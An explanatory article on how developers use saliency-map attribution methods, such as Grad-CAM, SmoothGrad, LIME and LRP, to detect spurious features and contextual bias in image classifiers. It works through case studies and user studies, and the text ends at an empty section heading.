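# Using saliency maps to find bias and bugs during AI development, and what it costs developers

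## Saliency maps, contextual bias and bugs in image classifiers

A saliency map is an overlay on a model's input, usually a photograph, that marks how much each part counted towards the model's output. An attribution method produces the marks, and two methods can give different maps for the same model and photograph. Developers, meaning anyone who builds, tests or repairs models professionally, use the maps to look for faults. If the map highlights something that should have no bearing on the answer, the model may be right for a bad reason.

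Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, built a model with this problem so they could watch developers look for it. The model sorts photographs of birds into ten species, including the Gila woodpecker, a desert bird. It is a ResNet, a common convolutional neural network (an image model that passes small filters across the picture, layer after layer). The researchers chose the training photographs so that every picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no picture of any other bird did. The model came to depend on the cactus. It correctly classifies a photograph of a Gila woodpecker perched on a cactus, but it bases the answer on the pixels showing the cactus.

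The cactus is a spurious feature, meaning it correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Contextual bias is the model's reliance on objects or backgrounds that accompany the target in the training data but do not define it. A bug is a defect in the data, the training or the code that makes a model fail, and here it is the lopsided collection of photographs. The distinction matters in practice because developers can add pictures of woodpeckers on fence posts to the collection, but they cannot directly delete a network's reliance on cacti.

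An explicit failure is a wrong prediction caused by a bug. For example, the model may misclassify the woodpecker on the fence post as another species. An implicit failure is a correct prediction based on irrelevant or incomplete features, as when the model identifies the woodpecker because of the cactus. Relying on an incomplete feature is a milder fault, because the feature belongs to the bird but is not enough to identify it reliably. The same classifier identified the monk parakeet by the colour green alone, which worked only because no other species in the collection was green.

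Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on test images, which are photographs not used in training. Accuracy can't reveal implicit failures, because these are correct answers reached for the wrong reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all 100 test photographs of Gila woodpeckers contain a cactus. A model that detects only cacti would score 100 out of 100, the same as a model that relies on the bird's plumage. If only 70 contained a cactus, the cactus detector would get up to 30 wrong, which would give the developer a clue, but the 70 correct answers would still be implicit failures and the score would not separate them from sound ones. Some of the test photographs that Balayn and colleagues used did lack a cactus, so accuracy partly revealed the woodpecker fault they had planted. They also planted a less visible fault, in which the model relied on the water to identify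 the hooded merganser, a duck. The training and test photographs matched in this respect, so the model's predictions were correct.

*Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022), an interactive article from Google's PAIR research group, compares two cat-and-dog classifiers that perform about equally well on 50 test images. One was trained on photographs in which every cat picture had a watermark in the corner, and the cat pictures in the test set have it too. On a second collection without the watermarks, that classifier labels almost every animal a dog. Most developers have no second collection free of the quirks in their own data, which is why a way to inspect single predictions is attractive.

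### How the maps come about

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, a survey of explanation methods for image models, trace it to work by Karen Simonyan and colleagues. A classifier turns the pixel values $x$ into a score $F_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The gradient of that score measures, for all the pixels at once, how much the score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. The plain gradient map shows the size of the change and ignores its direction:

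$$M_c(x)=\left|\frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The result is usually a hard-to-read scatter of bright specks, roughly concentrated around the things that matter.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed a remedy that sounds perverse, which is to add noise. The developer makes $n$ copies of the photograph, adds different random noise $\epsilon_i$ to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps:

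$$S_c(x)=\frac{M_c(x+\epsilon_1)+M_c(x+\epsilon_2)+\dots+M_c(x+\epsilon_n)}{n}$$

Here $S_c(x)$ is the smoothed map, and the noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The specks vary from copy to copy, so they cancel out, while the stable part of the signal stays. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), a review, gives the usual noise level as a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the averaged map is slightly less precise about the photograph itself because it describes the photograph's neighbourhood. The averaging also works on top of other gradient methods, such as Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a "baseline" image, often plain black, to the real one. Balayn and colleagues used SmoothGrad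 for their bird maps.

Class activation methods start from the inside of the network. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where in the picture some learned pattern occurs and how strongly. In the last such layer the patterns tend to be recognisable things like parts of objects. With Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, the developer weights each feature map by its influence on the class in question and adds them up:

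$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$ before the network converts scores into probabilities, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $A^k_{ij}$ is its value in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is therefore an average gradient. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

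Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps, each with four cells. The first responds to the bird, at the top left of the photograph, and the second to the cactus, at the bottom right. For the class "Gila woodpecker" the weights come out as 0.2 and 0.5:

$$0.2\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

No value is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing, and the map is brightest on the cactus. The bird pattern is stronger than the cactus pattern in this photograph (4 against 3), but its weight is smaller, so a given amount of cactus raises the woodpecker score two and a half times as much as the same amount of bird. If the cactus weight had been −0.5, its cell would have held −1.5 and the ReLU would have set it to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because negative regions probably belong to other classes,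 and without it their maps sometimes highlighted more than the class of interest. They also describe a variant that flips the sign of the gradients to highlight the regions whose removal would make the model more confident.

The sum accounts exactly for the score if the network averages each feature map and multiplies the averages by fixed class weights. With weights of 0.2 and 0.5, the score is the mean of the four cells above, 0.575, and about 65 per cent of it comes from the cactus. This is Class Activation Mapping, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises. Other networks may have several more layers between the feature maps and the score, and the weights are then a linear approximation to what those layers do.

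The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. The networks in the original Grad-CAM work had final grids of 14 by 14 cells, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. This is fine enough to locate a cactus but generally too coarse to show its spines.

Perturbation methods don't use gradients. In occlusion, the developer covers one square of the photograph with a grey or black box, runs the model, records how far the probability of the class drops, and then moves the box to the next square. In the Google PAIR example, covering the watermarked corner changes the prediction from cat to dog, which is direct evidence that the model relies on the watermark. But the result depends on the size of the box. With a finer grid, occlusion no longer picked out the watermark, because it measures the effect of covering one box at a time, not several together.

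*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which hides several parts of the photograph at once. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels (superpixels), makes many copies with random patches missing, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a much simpler model, typically a linear regression, that predicts the output from which patches were visible. Each patch's coefficient sets its brightness in the map. A coefficient of 0.6 for the cactus patch would mean that showing the cactus adds roughly 0.6 to the probability of "Gila woodpecker". The simple model is meant to hold only for this photograph and small alterations of it.

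### Choosing an attribution method

Running time is the easiest thing to compare. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) timed eleven methods on a single image with a ResNet-50 and reported the times as orders of magnitude. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) timed thirteen methods over 1,000 images and averaged the results across eight networks. The table lists both sets of timings, along with what each method needs and how fine a map it gives.

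| Method | Time per image, ResNet-50 (2022) | Time per image, mean of eight networks (2026) | Finest detail | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | about 0.01 s | 0.03 s | single pixels | gradients |
| SmoothGrad | about 20 times the plain gradient | 0.02 s | single pixels | gradients |
| Grad-CAM | about 0.01 s | 0.03 s | cells of a coarse grid | gradients and an inner layer |
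| Occlusion | no figure | 11 s | the covering box | inputs and outputs |
| LIME | about 10 s | 1.5 s | superpixels | inputs and outputs |

The 2026 figure for SmoothGrad is odd, because averaging many gradient maps should not take less time than computing one. The earlier factor of 20 makes more sense. Still, the gap between the fast methods and the perturbation methods is large in both columns, and it limits what a developer can do. Grad-CAM maps for 50,000 images would take about eight minutes at 0.01 seconds each, while LIME maps would take nearly six days at 10 seconds each.

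The slow methods have the advantage of not needing access to the model's internals. Boggust and colleagues interviewed a computational biologist who uses proprietary models through a web page that accepts data and returns predictions, but not gradients. No method in their survey was both efficient and independent of the model's internals. Developers debugging their own models already have access to the internals, so this advantage matters little for most of the work discussed here.

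Gradient methods and Grad-CAM both take little compute, but gradient maps show finer detail, while Grad-CAM better distinguishes one class from another. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that fine-grained methods of the gradient type produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" when both animals were in the photograph, whereas Grad-CAM separated them. They multiplied the two kinds of map together to get some of the detail of one and some of the class specificity of the other. The coarse Grad-CAM map is probably enough to find a fault involving something the size of a cactus, but it may not be enough for one involving a small printed mark.

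*Saliency Cards* is a framework for choosing saliency methods more carefully. Boggust and colleagues drew ten attributes from 25 papers that introduced methods and 33 evaluations, and each "card" records how one method does on them. Five attributes concern how the method works: whether it returns the same map every time, how much the map depends on the method's settings, how much access to the model it needs, how much computation it needs, and how easily an outsider can understand what its values mean. Three concern sensitivity, or whether the map changes when the input, the label or the model changes in a way that matters. The last two concern how a viewer perceives the map: whether it highlights only a few features, and whether the features that stand out are the ones the method computed as important. Boggust and colleagues leave out faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches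 what the model actually computes, because they think the term is too broad to guide a choice. They split it up instead, mainly into the three sensitivity attributes.

They tried the cards on nine people, eight of whom had used attribution methods before and had chosen them largely because other people used them. When shown the attributes, the nine had different priorities. A radiologist insisted on a method that produces the same map every time. An interviewee who uses maps to find spurious correlations liked the random methods, because repeated runs might reveal several sets of features that are each sufficient for the answer. Another preferred maps that highlight too much over maps that might miss a spurious feature. A method's settings can also make its maps misleading. For example, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline treats black pixels as unimportant by construction, even though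 a black line in an X-ray may be the fracture.

For finding bugs, sensitivity to the label should rank high among the ten. A map that looks the same whichever species the developer asks about can't help explain why the model chose the woodpecker. Developers can also ask more specific questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes maps for "why a husky?", maps for "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?", and maps for a whole group ("why a dog?"). Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients in their ordinary form address the first kind. The bird classifier's ten species include three woodpeckers, the Gila, the downy and the hairy. A map for "why Gila?" might well highlight both the beak and the cactus, while a map for "why Gila and not hairy?" should drop the features the two birds share and leave the cactus.

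How well the maps land on the object is a poor way to choose a saliency method. The Pointing Game, a common benchmark, counts a hit when the brightest pixel falls on the labeled object. For the woodpecker model, an accurate map would put that pixel on the cactus and score a miss. Boggust and colleagues therefore want such tests used only where the model is known to rely on the object.

### One image or many

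Every map so far is a local explanation, which explains one output for one input. A global explanation summarises the features a model uses across many inputs. The difference matters because a cactus highlighted in one map could be a fluke. In interviews with Balayn and colleagues, developers described forming a guess from one image and checking it against others by hand. Some wished for a summary such as "in 80 per cent of the images it classified as Gila woodpecker, the model used the cactus".

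Such a summary can be built from local maps. Those researchers used software to compute saliency maps for a sample of test images from every class. Crowd workers then described what the bright areas contained ("cactus", "red crown"), and a statistical step identified the features, or combinations of features, associated with each predicted class. The output is a ranked list of these features in words. Because the list depends on the maps, an attribution method that highlights the wrong areas will make the list wrong too.

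### Vision transformers

Many studies of developers call the region that a saliency map highlights the "model attention". This is easily confused with the attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models and many image models. Model attention in these studies is the result of applying an attribution method to a trained model of any type, whereas transformer attention is part of the model's own computation. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers (a token), and in every layer calculates how much each token should draw on every other. Many vision transformers also have an extra token, the class token, from which the model computes its prediction.

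Gradients, occlusion and LIME carry over to these models as they are. Grad-CAM needs a grid, and as Nishankar and colleagues describe, the usual adaptation drops the class token and rearranges the patch tokens from a late layer into rows and columns, which then serve as feature maps. Two other methods exist only for transformers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights through the layers:

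$$R_L=\tfrac{1}{2}(A_L+I)\,R_{L-1}$$

Here $A_L$ is layer $L$'s table of attention weights, averaged over the parallel "heads" that compute them, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the information each token carries forward unchanged. The starting value $R_0$ is also the identity. The map is the class token's row of the final table. The formula doesn't include a class score, so the map is the same for "Gila woodpecker" as for "hairy woodpecker". AttnLRP, by contrast, starts from the class score and passes it backwards as "relevance", with special rules for dividing it up inside the attention layers.

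Nguyen and colleagues argue that class activation methods do not suit vision transformers, which have no convolutional layers, and that attention weights alone can mislead. Measurements by Nishankar and colleagues support the second claim better than the first. On a standard vision transformer, Grad-CAM scored 0.93 in the Pointing Game and attention rollout scored 0.64. A random point scored 0.61 because the target was a large box around the object. On a stricter measure, the share of the map's brightness that falls inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored 0.56 on the transformer and 0.58 on a ResNet-50, compared with 0.18 for a random map. These tests have the weakness described above, since some of the brightness outside the target may fall on background that the models do use.

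Grad-CAM did fail on EfficientViT, a family of transformers whose form of attention takes less computation. On the larger of the two versions that Nishankar and colleagues tested, it scored 0.55 in the Pointing Game, below the score for a randomly chosen point. Across all eight networks, the rankings of the methods had an average correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order every time. The benchmark is a preprint with a single run per method, and its networks differ in size as well as design, so the exact figures may change. But a method's good record on convolutional networks is still weak evidence about how it will do on a transformer. The specialised methods do not yet fill the gap, because attention rollout and AttnLRP were usable on only one of the seven transformers in the benchmark.

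## Faults that saliency maps have exposed

A saliency map that highlights a cactus gives the developer a reason to suspect the model, but the attribution method may have marked the wrong pixels. To show that the model relies on the cactus, the developer has to make a change and see how the predictions respond, for example by painting the cactus out of the photograph or retraining the model on woodpeckers without one. How thoroughly researchers ran such tests varies a lot among the best-known cases.

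### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues tried Grad-CAM on a model that classifies photographs of people as doctors or nurses. They took VGG-16, a convolutional network already trained to classify everyday objects, and trained it further on the top 250 results for each word from a popular image search engine. The model did well on other images from the same search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82 per cent.

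The Grad-CAM maps were bright on faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the model was telling men from women. The model had also labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors, which fitted this explanation. The training data fitted it too, with men in 78 per cent of the doctor pictures and women in 93 per cent of the nurse pictures. A rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right 85.5 per cent of the time with that mix, but only half the time on a collection with equal numbers of men and women in both jobs.

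The researchers then added pictures of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping the number of pictures per class the same. The retrained model reached 90 per cent accuracy on what they describe as a more balanced test set. In the examples they show, its maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

This is fairly good evidence that the skewed data hurt the model, and weaker evidence that the model relied on faces and hair. The errors and the retraining both suggest that it used gender, but clothing or build could also have indicated a person's gender. The two accuracy figures may also come from different test images, in which case part of the eight-point gain has nothing to do with the model. A table of errors by gender would have revealed the fault too, but only if someone had thought to check gender, and here that idea came from the map.

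*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) returned to the doctor and nurse problem and tried to turn Grad-CAM maps into a measure of bias. One candidate was the number of wrong predictions with biased-looking maps, divided by the number of all biased-looking maps. These wrong predictions were much more common in the groups that suffer from the bias. Yet the measure underestimated the bias because it counts only the cases that ended in an error. If the model correctly classifies a male doctor because of his haircut, the measure does not count this implicit failure as bias.

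### The horse and the photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, edited the photographs themselves. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One classifier was a convolutional network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image statistically and feeds the summary to a linear model. On horses the two did about equally well, with average precision of 81.6 and 80.5 per cent. (Average precision measures how reliably a model ranks the photographs with a horse above those without.)

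For the maps they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's score and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in one layer, and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ in the layer below contributed to unit $j$. If a unit has relevance 10 and two units below contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. The total relevance is the same in every layer, so the pixel values add up to the original score.

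For a benchmark's horse photographs, a convolutional network's saliency maps were bright on the horse and its rider. For some of the photographs, a Fisher vector classifier's maps were brightest in the lower left corner, on a small copyright line giving the image's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this kind of tag, all from a single horse-themed image repository. The tag appeared in both the training and test photographs. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing it.

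Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the convolutional network. In the test set, the Fisher vector classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones. From these benchmark results, they expect it to miss horses in real-world photographs, but they did not measure its accuracy there.

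This classifier also used shortcuts other than the tag. It recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured this kind of contextual bias for whole classes, using the hand-drawn boxes around the objects in PASCAL VOC. They divided the average positive relevance of the pixels outside the box by the average inside it. A high ratio means the classifier relies mostly on the surroundings. The convolutional network had much lower ratios for most classes. The exceptions were chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear in the same cluttered rooms.

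The maps also suggested that the convolutional network did not rely on show-jumping hurdles to recognize horses. Both classifiers did better on horse photographs that contained a hurdle, but the scores alone could not show whether the hurdles were the reason. The photographers had often caught these horses head-on in mid-jump, and both classifiers did better on tall, upright horses in general. The Fisher vector classifier's maps were bright on the hurdles, while the network's were bright on the horses and the riders' knees. Map evidence that a classifier lacks a fault needs a further test, as does evidence that it has one, and painting out the hurdles would have been an obvious test here.

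### Sorting the maps of a whole dataset

To find the tag this way, experts had to go through maps one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person only has to look at a few from each. SpRAy analyzes one class at a time and works as follows.

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small grid. The researchers used 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
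3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it. The number of neighbours is the logarithm of the number of images, so it stays small.
4. Write the links as a matrix and compute its eigenvalues, which indicate how many groups there are.
5. Assign each map to a group and show the groups to a person.

The fourth step does most of the work. Let $W$ be a table with a 1 wherever two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be a diagonal table of how many links each map has. The matrix in question is the graph Laplacian, $L=D-W$. Suppose, with an invented example, that a class has five images. Three maps are bright on the horse and linked to each other, and two are bright on the tag and linked to each other:

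$$L=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0&0\\-1&-1&2&0&0\\0&0&0&1&-1\\0&0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the number of zeros equals the number of separate groups. To see why, we can give each of the three horse maps the value 1 and each of the tag maps the value 0. Multiplying by $L$ then adds up the differences between each map's value and its neighbours' values. Every sum is zero because no map has a neighbour with a different value. Swapping the 1s and 0s gives the second zero eigenvalue.

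Real maps rarely fall into completely separate groups. If one of the horse maps also resembles one of the tag maps, a link joins the two groups, and the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one is now exactly zero, but the largest jump (the eigengap) still comes after the second, so two groups is still the best interpretation. SpRAy searches for this jump. The researchers used a version of $L$ that allows comparison between classes of different sizes.

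For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. Of the four groups of maps, one was bright on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one from upright photographs and the other from wide ones. The same procedure found only one group in the photographs and only one in the convolutional network's maps. The division therefore came from how this classifier used the photographs and was not visible in the photographs themselves. The researchers also ranked the 20 classes by how cleanly their maps separated, and horses came first, so a developer would have known to inspect that class first.

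The tag probably formed two groups because it falls in a different part of the grid when the photograph is upright. Grouping may therefore work less well for a cactus, which can be anywhere in the picture, than for a tag, which stays near one corner, because maps that are bright in different places may not end up in the same group. The method also doesn't identify which groups are faults, so a person has to judge that the horse-and-rider group is what a developer would hope to see and that the tag groups are not.

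SpRAy found a fault in how the convolutional network recognised aeroplanes, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected its maps for all 20 classes by hand. It separated out a small group of aeroplane maps that were bright along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square inputs, so the researchers had padded wide photographs by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane photographs this usually produces bands of plain blue sky, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane.

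They tested this by filling the borders in other ways. On aeroplane photographs, random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, while sky blue lowered it much less. On photographs without aeroplanes, plain borders of a suitable colour raised the score, more at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network usually recognised the aeroplane itself too, and did not depend mainly on the borders. The researchers warn that a camera pointed at the sky might set off many false detections, though this too is a forecast.

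### Chest X-rays

In medical imaging, tests on new data have often come before saliency maps. John Zech and colleagues, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), trained convolutional networks on X-rays from some American hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from others. The networks often did worse at the new hospitals. Pneumonia was far more common in X-rays from one source than from another, and a network could tell the sources apart almost without error, so the hospital of origin was a useful clue to the diagnosis. The heat maps sometimes highlighted the metal tokens that radiographers place in the frame.

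To confirm that the hospital mattered, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of two hospitals. When the difference was large, scores improved on new X-rays from those two hospitals but not on X-rays from a third. This experiment is stronger evidence than the maps, and it covers every trace a hospital leaves on its images, including any too faint or spread out for a map to show.

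*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), by Alex DeGrave and colleagues, reported a similar problem with models for detecting COVID-19. The models did well on X-rays from the sources of their training data and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps were bright on printed markers and image edges as well as on the lungs. In both cases, testing at another hospital showed that something was wrong, and the maps helped narrow down what it was.

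The choice of attribution method also matters. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) cites the metal tokens as an example of a dangerous shortcut. It points out that Grad-CAM averages its gradients over the whole grid, so its maps may highlight places the model did not use. A doctor who sees a bright lung on a Grad-CAM map can't be certain that the model used the lung.

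### A planted bias with a known answer

In all these cases, the researchers had to work out afterwards whether the map was right. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, instead planted a contextual bias and then checked whether several attribution methods could find it. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or rider, to every pixel in an image, and the developer can ask which surroundings the model needs to label a particular object.

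Grid saliency answers this by removal. It first replaces everything outside the object with a constant colour. It then searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that has to return before the model is as confident about the object as it was originally:

$$M^*=\arg\min_M\;\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1+\frac{\lVert R\circ\max\left(f_c(x)-f_c(x_M),\,0\right)\rVert_1}{\lVert R\rVert_1}$$

The map $M$ has values between 0 (removed) and 1 (restored), and $x_M$ is the image with the object's surroundings restored according to $M$. $R$ marks the object's pixels, and $f_c$ is the model's confidence in class $c$ at each pixel. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large maps. The second penalises any loss of confidence inside the object. If the model can label the object without its surroundings, the best map is 0 everywhere.

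The test images were 64 pixels square and showed handwritten digits on a background with one texture in the top half and another in the bottom half. In the biased versions, one digit always appeared with a particular texture in one of the halves. No other digit had that texture when the bias was strong, but others sometimes did when it was weak. The researchers trained a U-Net, a convolutional network for segmentation, on each version.

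Tests run before any maps were computed showed that the networks had picked up the bias. On images with randomly assigned textures, the networks segmented the biased digit clearly worse, and the strong bias reduced performance more than the weak one. Similar digits were also affected. For example, a bias planted in the nines made the network worse at segmenting fours.

They then measured what share of each map's brightness outside the digit fell in the half with the planted texture. A map unaffected by the bias would score about 0.5, because the texture filled half the background. Grid saliency scored above 0.9 for both the strong and the weak bias. Adapted versions of the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored around 0.5. Integrated Gradients highlighted the background around biased digits, but also around unbiased ones, so a developer would have trouble using it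 to tell which digits were biased.

The result for SmoothGrad raises some doubt about the bird maps, which Balayn and colleagues made with the same method. It may not carry over to them, though, because a texture that fills half of a tiny image is very different from a cactus, and segmentation is a different task from classification. The test was also easy for grid saliency in some respects, because its maps had only 4 by 4 cells and only had to pick out the correct half.

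Hoyer and colleagues also applied the method to 500 real street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, where nobody knows which surroundings the map should highlight. When the model correctly labelled a rider, 22 per cent of the map's brightness in the surroundings fell on bicycles. When it mistook a rider for a pedestrian, the share on bicycles was 10 per cent, and the share on buildings rose from 11 to 24 per cent. It is plausible that the surroundings influenced the label, but confirming this would take a further test. The researchers ran such a test on a photograph of a cow on a road, which a model had labelled a horse. Grid saliency highlighted surroundings that supported the mistake, and when the researchers removed them, the model labelled the animal a cow.

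### Removing tokens from a vision transformer

The work described so far used convolutional networks and, in one case, an even older design. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use a vision transformer's ability to process an image with some of its patches missing. A convolutional network needs a full rectangle of pixels, so occlusion has to cover a region with something, such as a grey box, and the model may react to the box itself. With a transformer, the developer can delete a patch's token without replacing it.

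The standard model in their tests cuts an image into 196 patches. They delete one token at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class drops:

$$\Delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the confidence with all tokens present and $\hat y_{-k}$ is the confidence without token $k$. The 196 differences form a saliency map, which takes 197 runs of the model to compute. Two scores compare the tokens outside the object's box with those inside it. The Average Token Spuriosity Index divides the mean influence outside by the mean influence inside, which is almost the ratio that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used for boats and horses. The Maximum Token Spuriosity Index divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside. A value above 1 on either score suggests a spurious feature.

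The average and maximum indices can disagree. In an invented example, a bird's box contains 50 tokens with a mean influence of 0.004 and a maximum of 0.02. Outside the box, one token on a watermark has an influence of 0.10, and the other 145 tokens have 0.0005 each. The average index is about 0.3, which looks harmless. The maximum index is 5, because removing one small piece of the watermark affects the output more than removing any piece of the bird.

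Kang and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, the training method strongly affects how much a model relies on spurious features, even when the architecture is the same. In some classes, several models relied strongly on things outside the object for many images. Common causes included watermarks and background artefacts. When several models share a fault, the dataset is probably the source. The reliance scores apply to correctly classified images, so they are meant to catch models that reach the right answer using the wrong features.

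Each score measures the effect of deleting a token, so it is already a small test of how much the model relies on that token. However, the effect measured is a drop in confidence, and the model's answer may stay the same. The scores also do not show how much accuracy would fall on new photographs. The method needs a box around every object and treats everything inside the box as legitimate, so a model that recognised the monk parakeet only by its green colour would pass. It could also miss a cue that covers many patches, just as occlusion with small boxes missed the Google PAIR watermark.

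### Finding cues without a map

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding spurious features without saliency maps. The method needs only the probabilities that a classifier returns, so it also works on proprietary models. It starts with a short description such as "a picture of a bird". An image generator turns the description into a picture, and the classifier returns the probability of the class being tested. One language model suggests changes based on whether the probability is rising or falling, and another rewrites the description. The loop runs for up to 1,000 rounds, which takes just over four hours per class at about 15 seconds a round on two high-end graphics processors.

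To find spurious features, the researchers take the generated pictures that the classifier is most confident about, have a vision-language model list the contents of each, and count the words. They tried this on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match the kind of bird. The most frequent words included "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds. Relying on water is the same fault that Balayn and colleagues planted in their hooded mergansers.

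The word counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because image generators learn from ordinary photographs, in which land birds often sit on branches. A generator may therefore add a branch whether or not the classifier uses it. To check the words, Carnemolla and colleagues used them to sort the training images into those that fit the bias and those that go against it. They then retrained a classifier to do well on both. The retrained classifier was 88.6 per cent accurate on its worst group, such as water birds on land. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it reached 90.01 per cent, which matched retraining with the true groups. The words were therefore accurate enough to sort the images, although this step requires the training data.

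Because Waterbirds has a known bias, this test had a known right answer, as with the digits. The output is a list of words for a whole class. A developer can learn from it that water may be a problem, but not whether the model used the water in a particular photograph. Checking that still requires a local explanation or an edited copy of the image.

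## Do the maps help people recognise a biased model?

The researchers who found the photographer's tag and the sky-blue borders specialise in explaining models. A developer with a deadline, or a tester who has never trained a model, might look at the same maps and notice nothing. Several research groups have tested this experimentally, with mixed results.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications on how saliency maps affect people's performance on image tasks. Most of the models were ResNets, VGGs or Inceptions, which are all convolutional networks. Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no maps, 55 per cent reported that maps improved performance, 30 per cent that they worsened it and 70 per cent that they had no effect. The figures overlap because a study can report different effects in different conditions. Maps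 rarely helped people classify images themselves. They helped more when people had to judge the model, and the evidence of a benefit was most consistent when people were looking for bugs or biases.

Eight publications support that finding:

- Ribeiro and colleagues, in the paper that introduced LIME (2016), asked people about a model before and after showing them its maps.
- Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, had 54 people rate sound and faulty models.
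- Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, had 200 people rate models, some with maps and some without.
- Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, trained people to predict a model's answers, with and without maps.
- Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT* (2023), used the same kind of prediction task.
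- Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, in *From attribution maps to human-understandable explanations through concept relevance propagation* (2023), asked people whether a model had relied on an artefact in the data.
- Balayn and colleagues (2022) interviewed developers and watched them debug the bird classifier.
- Sun, Gao and colleagues, in *Designing a direct feedback loop between humans and Convolutional Neural Networks through local explanations* (2023), interviewed developers and had some of them try out a prototype.

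The last two rest largely on developers' own accounts or on sessions without a control group. Of the other six, only Colin, Fel, and the second Adebayo paper seem to have compared maps with no maps in a controlled way. In the LIME study, the same people were questioned twice, Achtibat and colleagues compared their participants with random guessing, and the first Adebayo paper describes no condition without maps. Müller's table also lists a ninth publication under bias detection, in which the maps did not help. The review set no minimum standard for methods, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical tests.

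### Huskies, wolves and foxes

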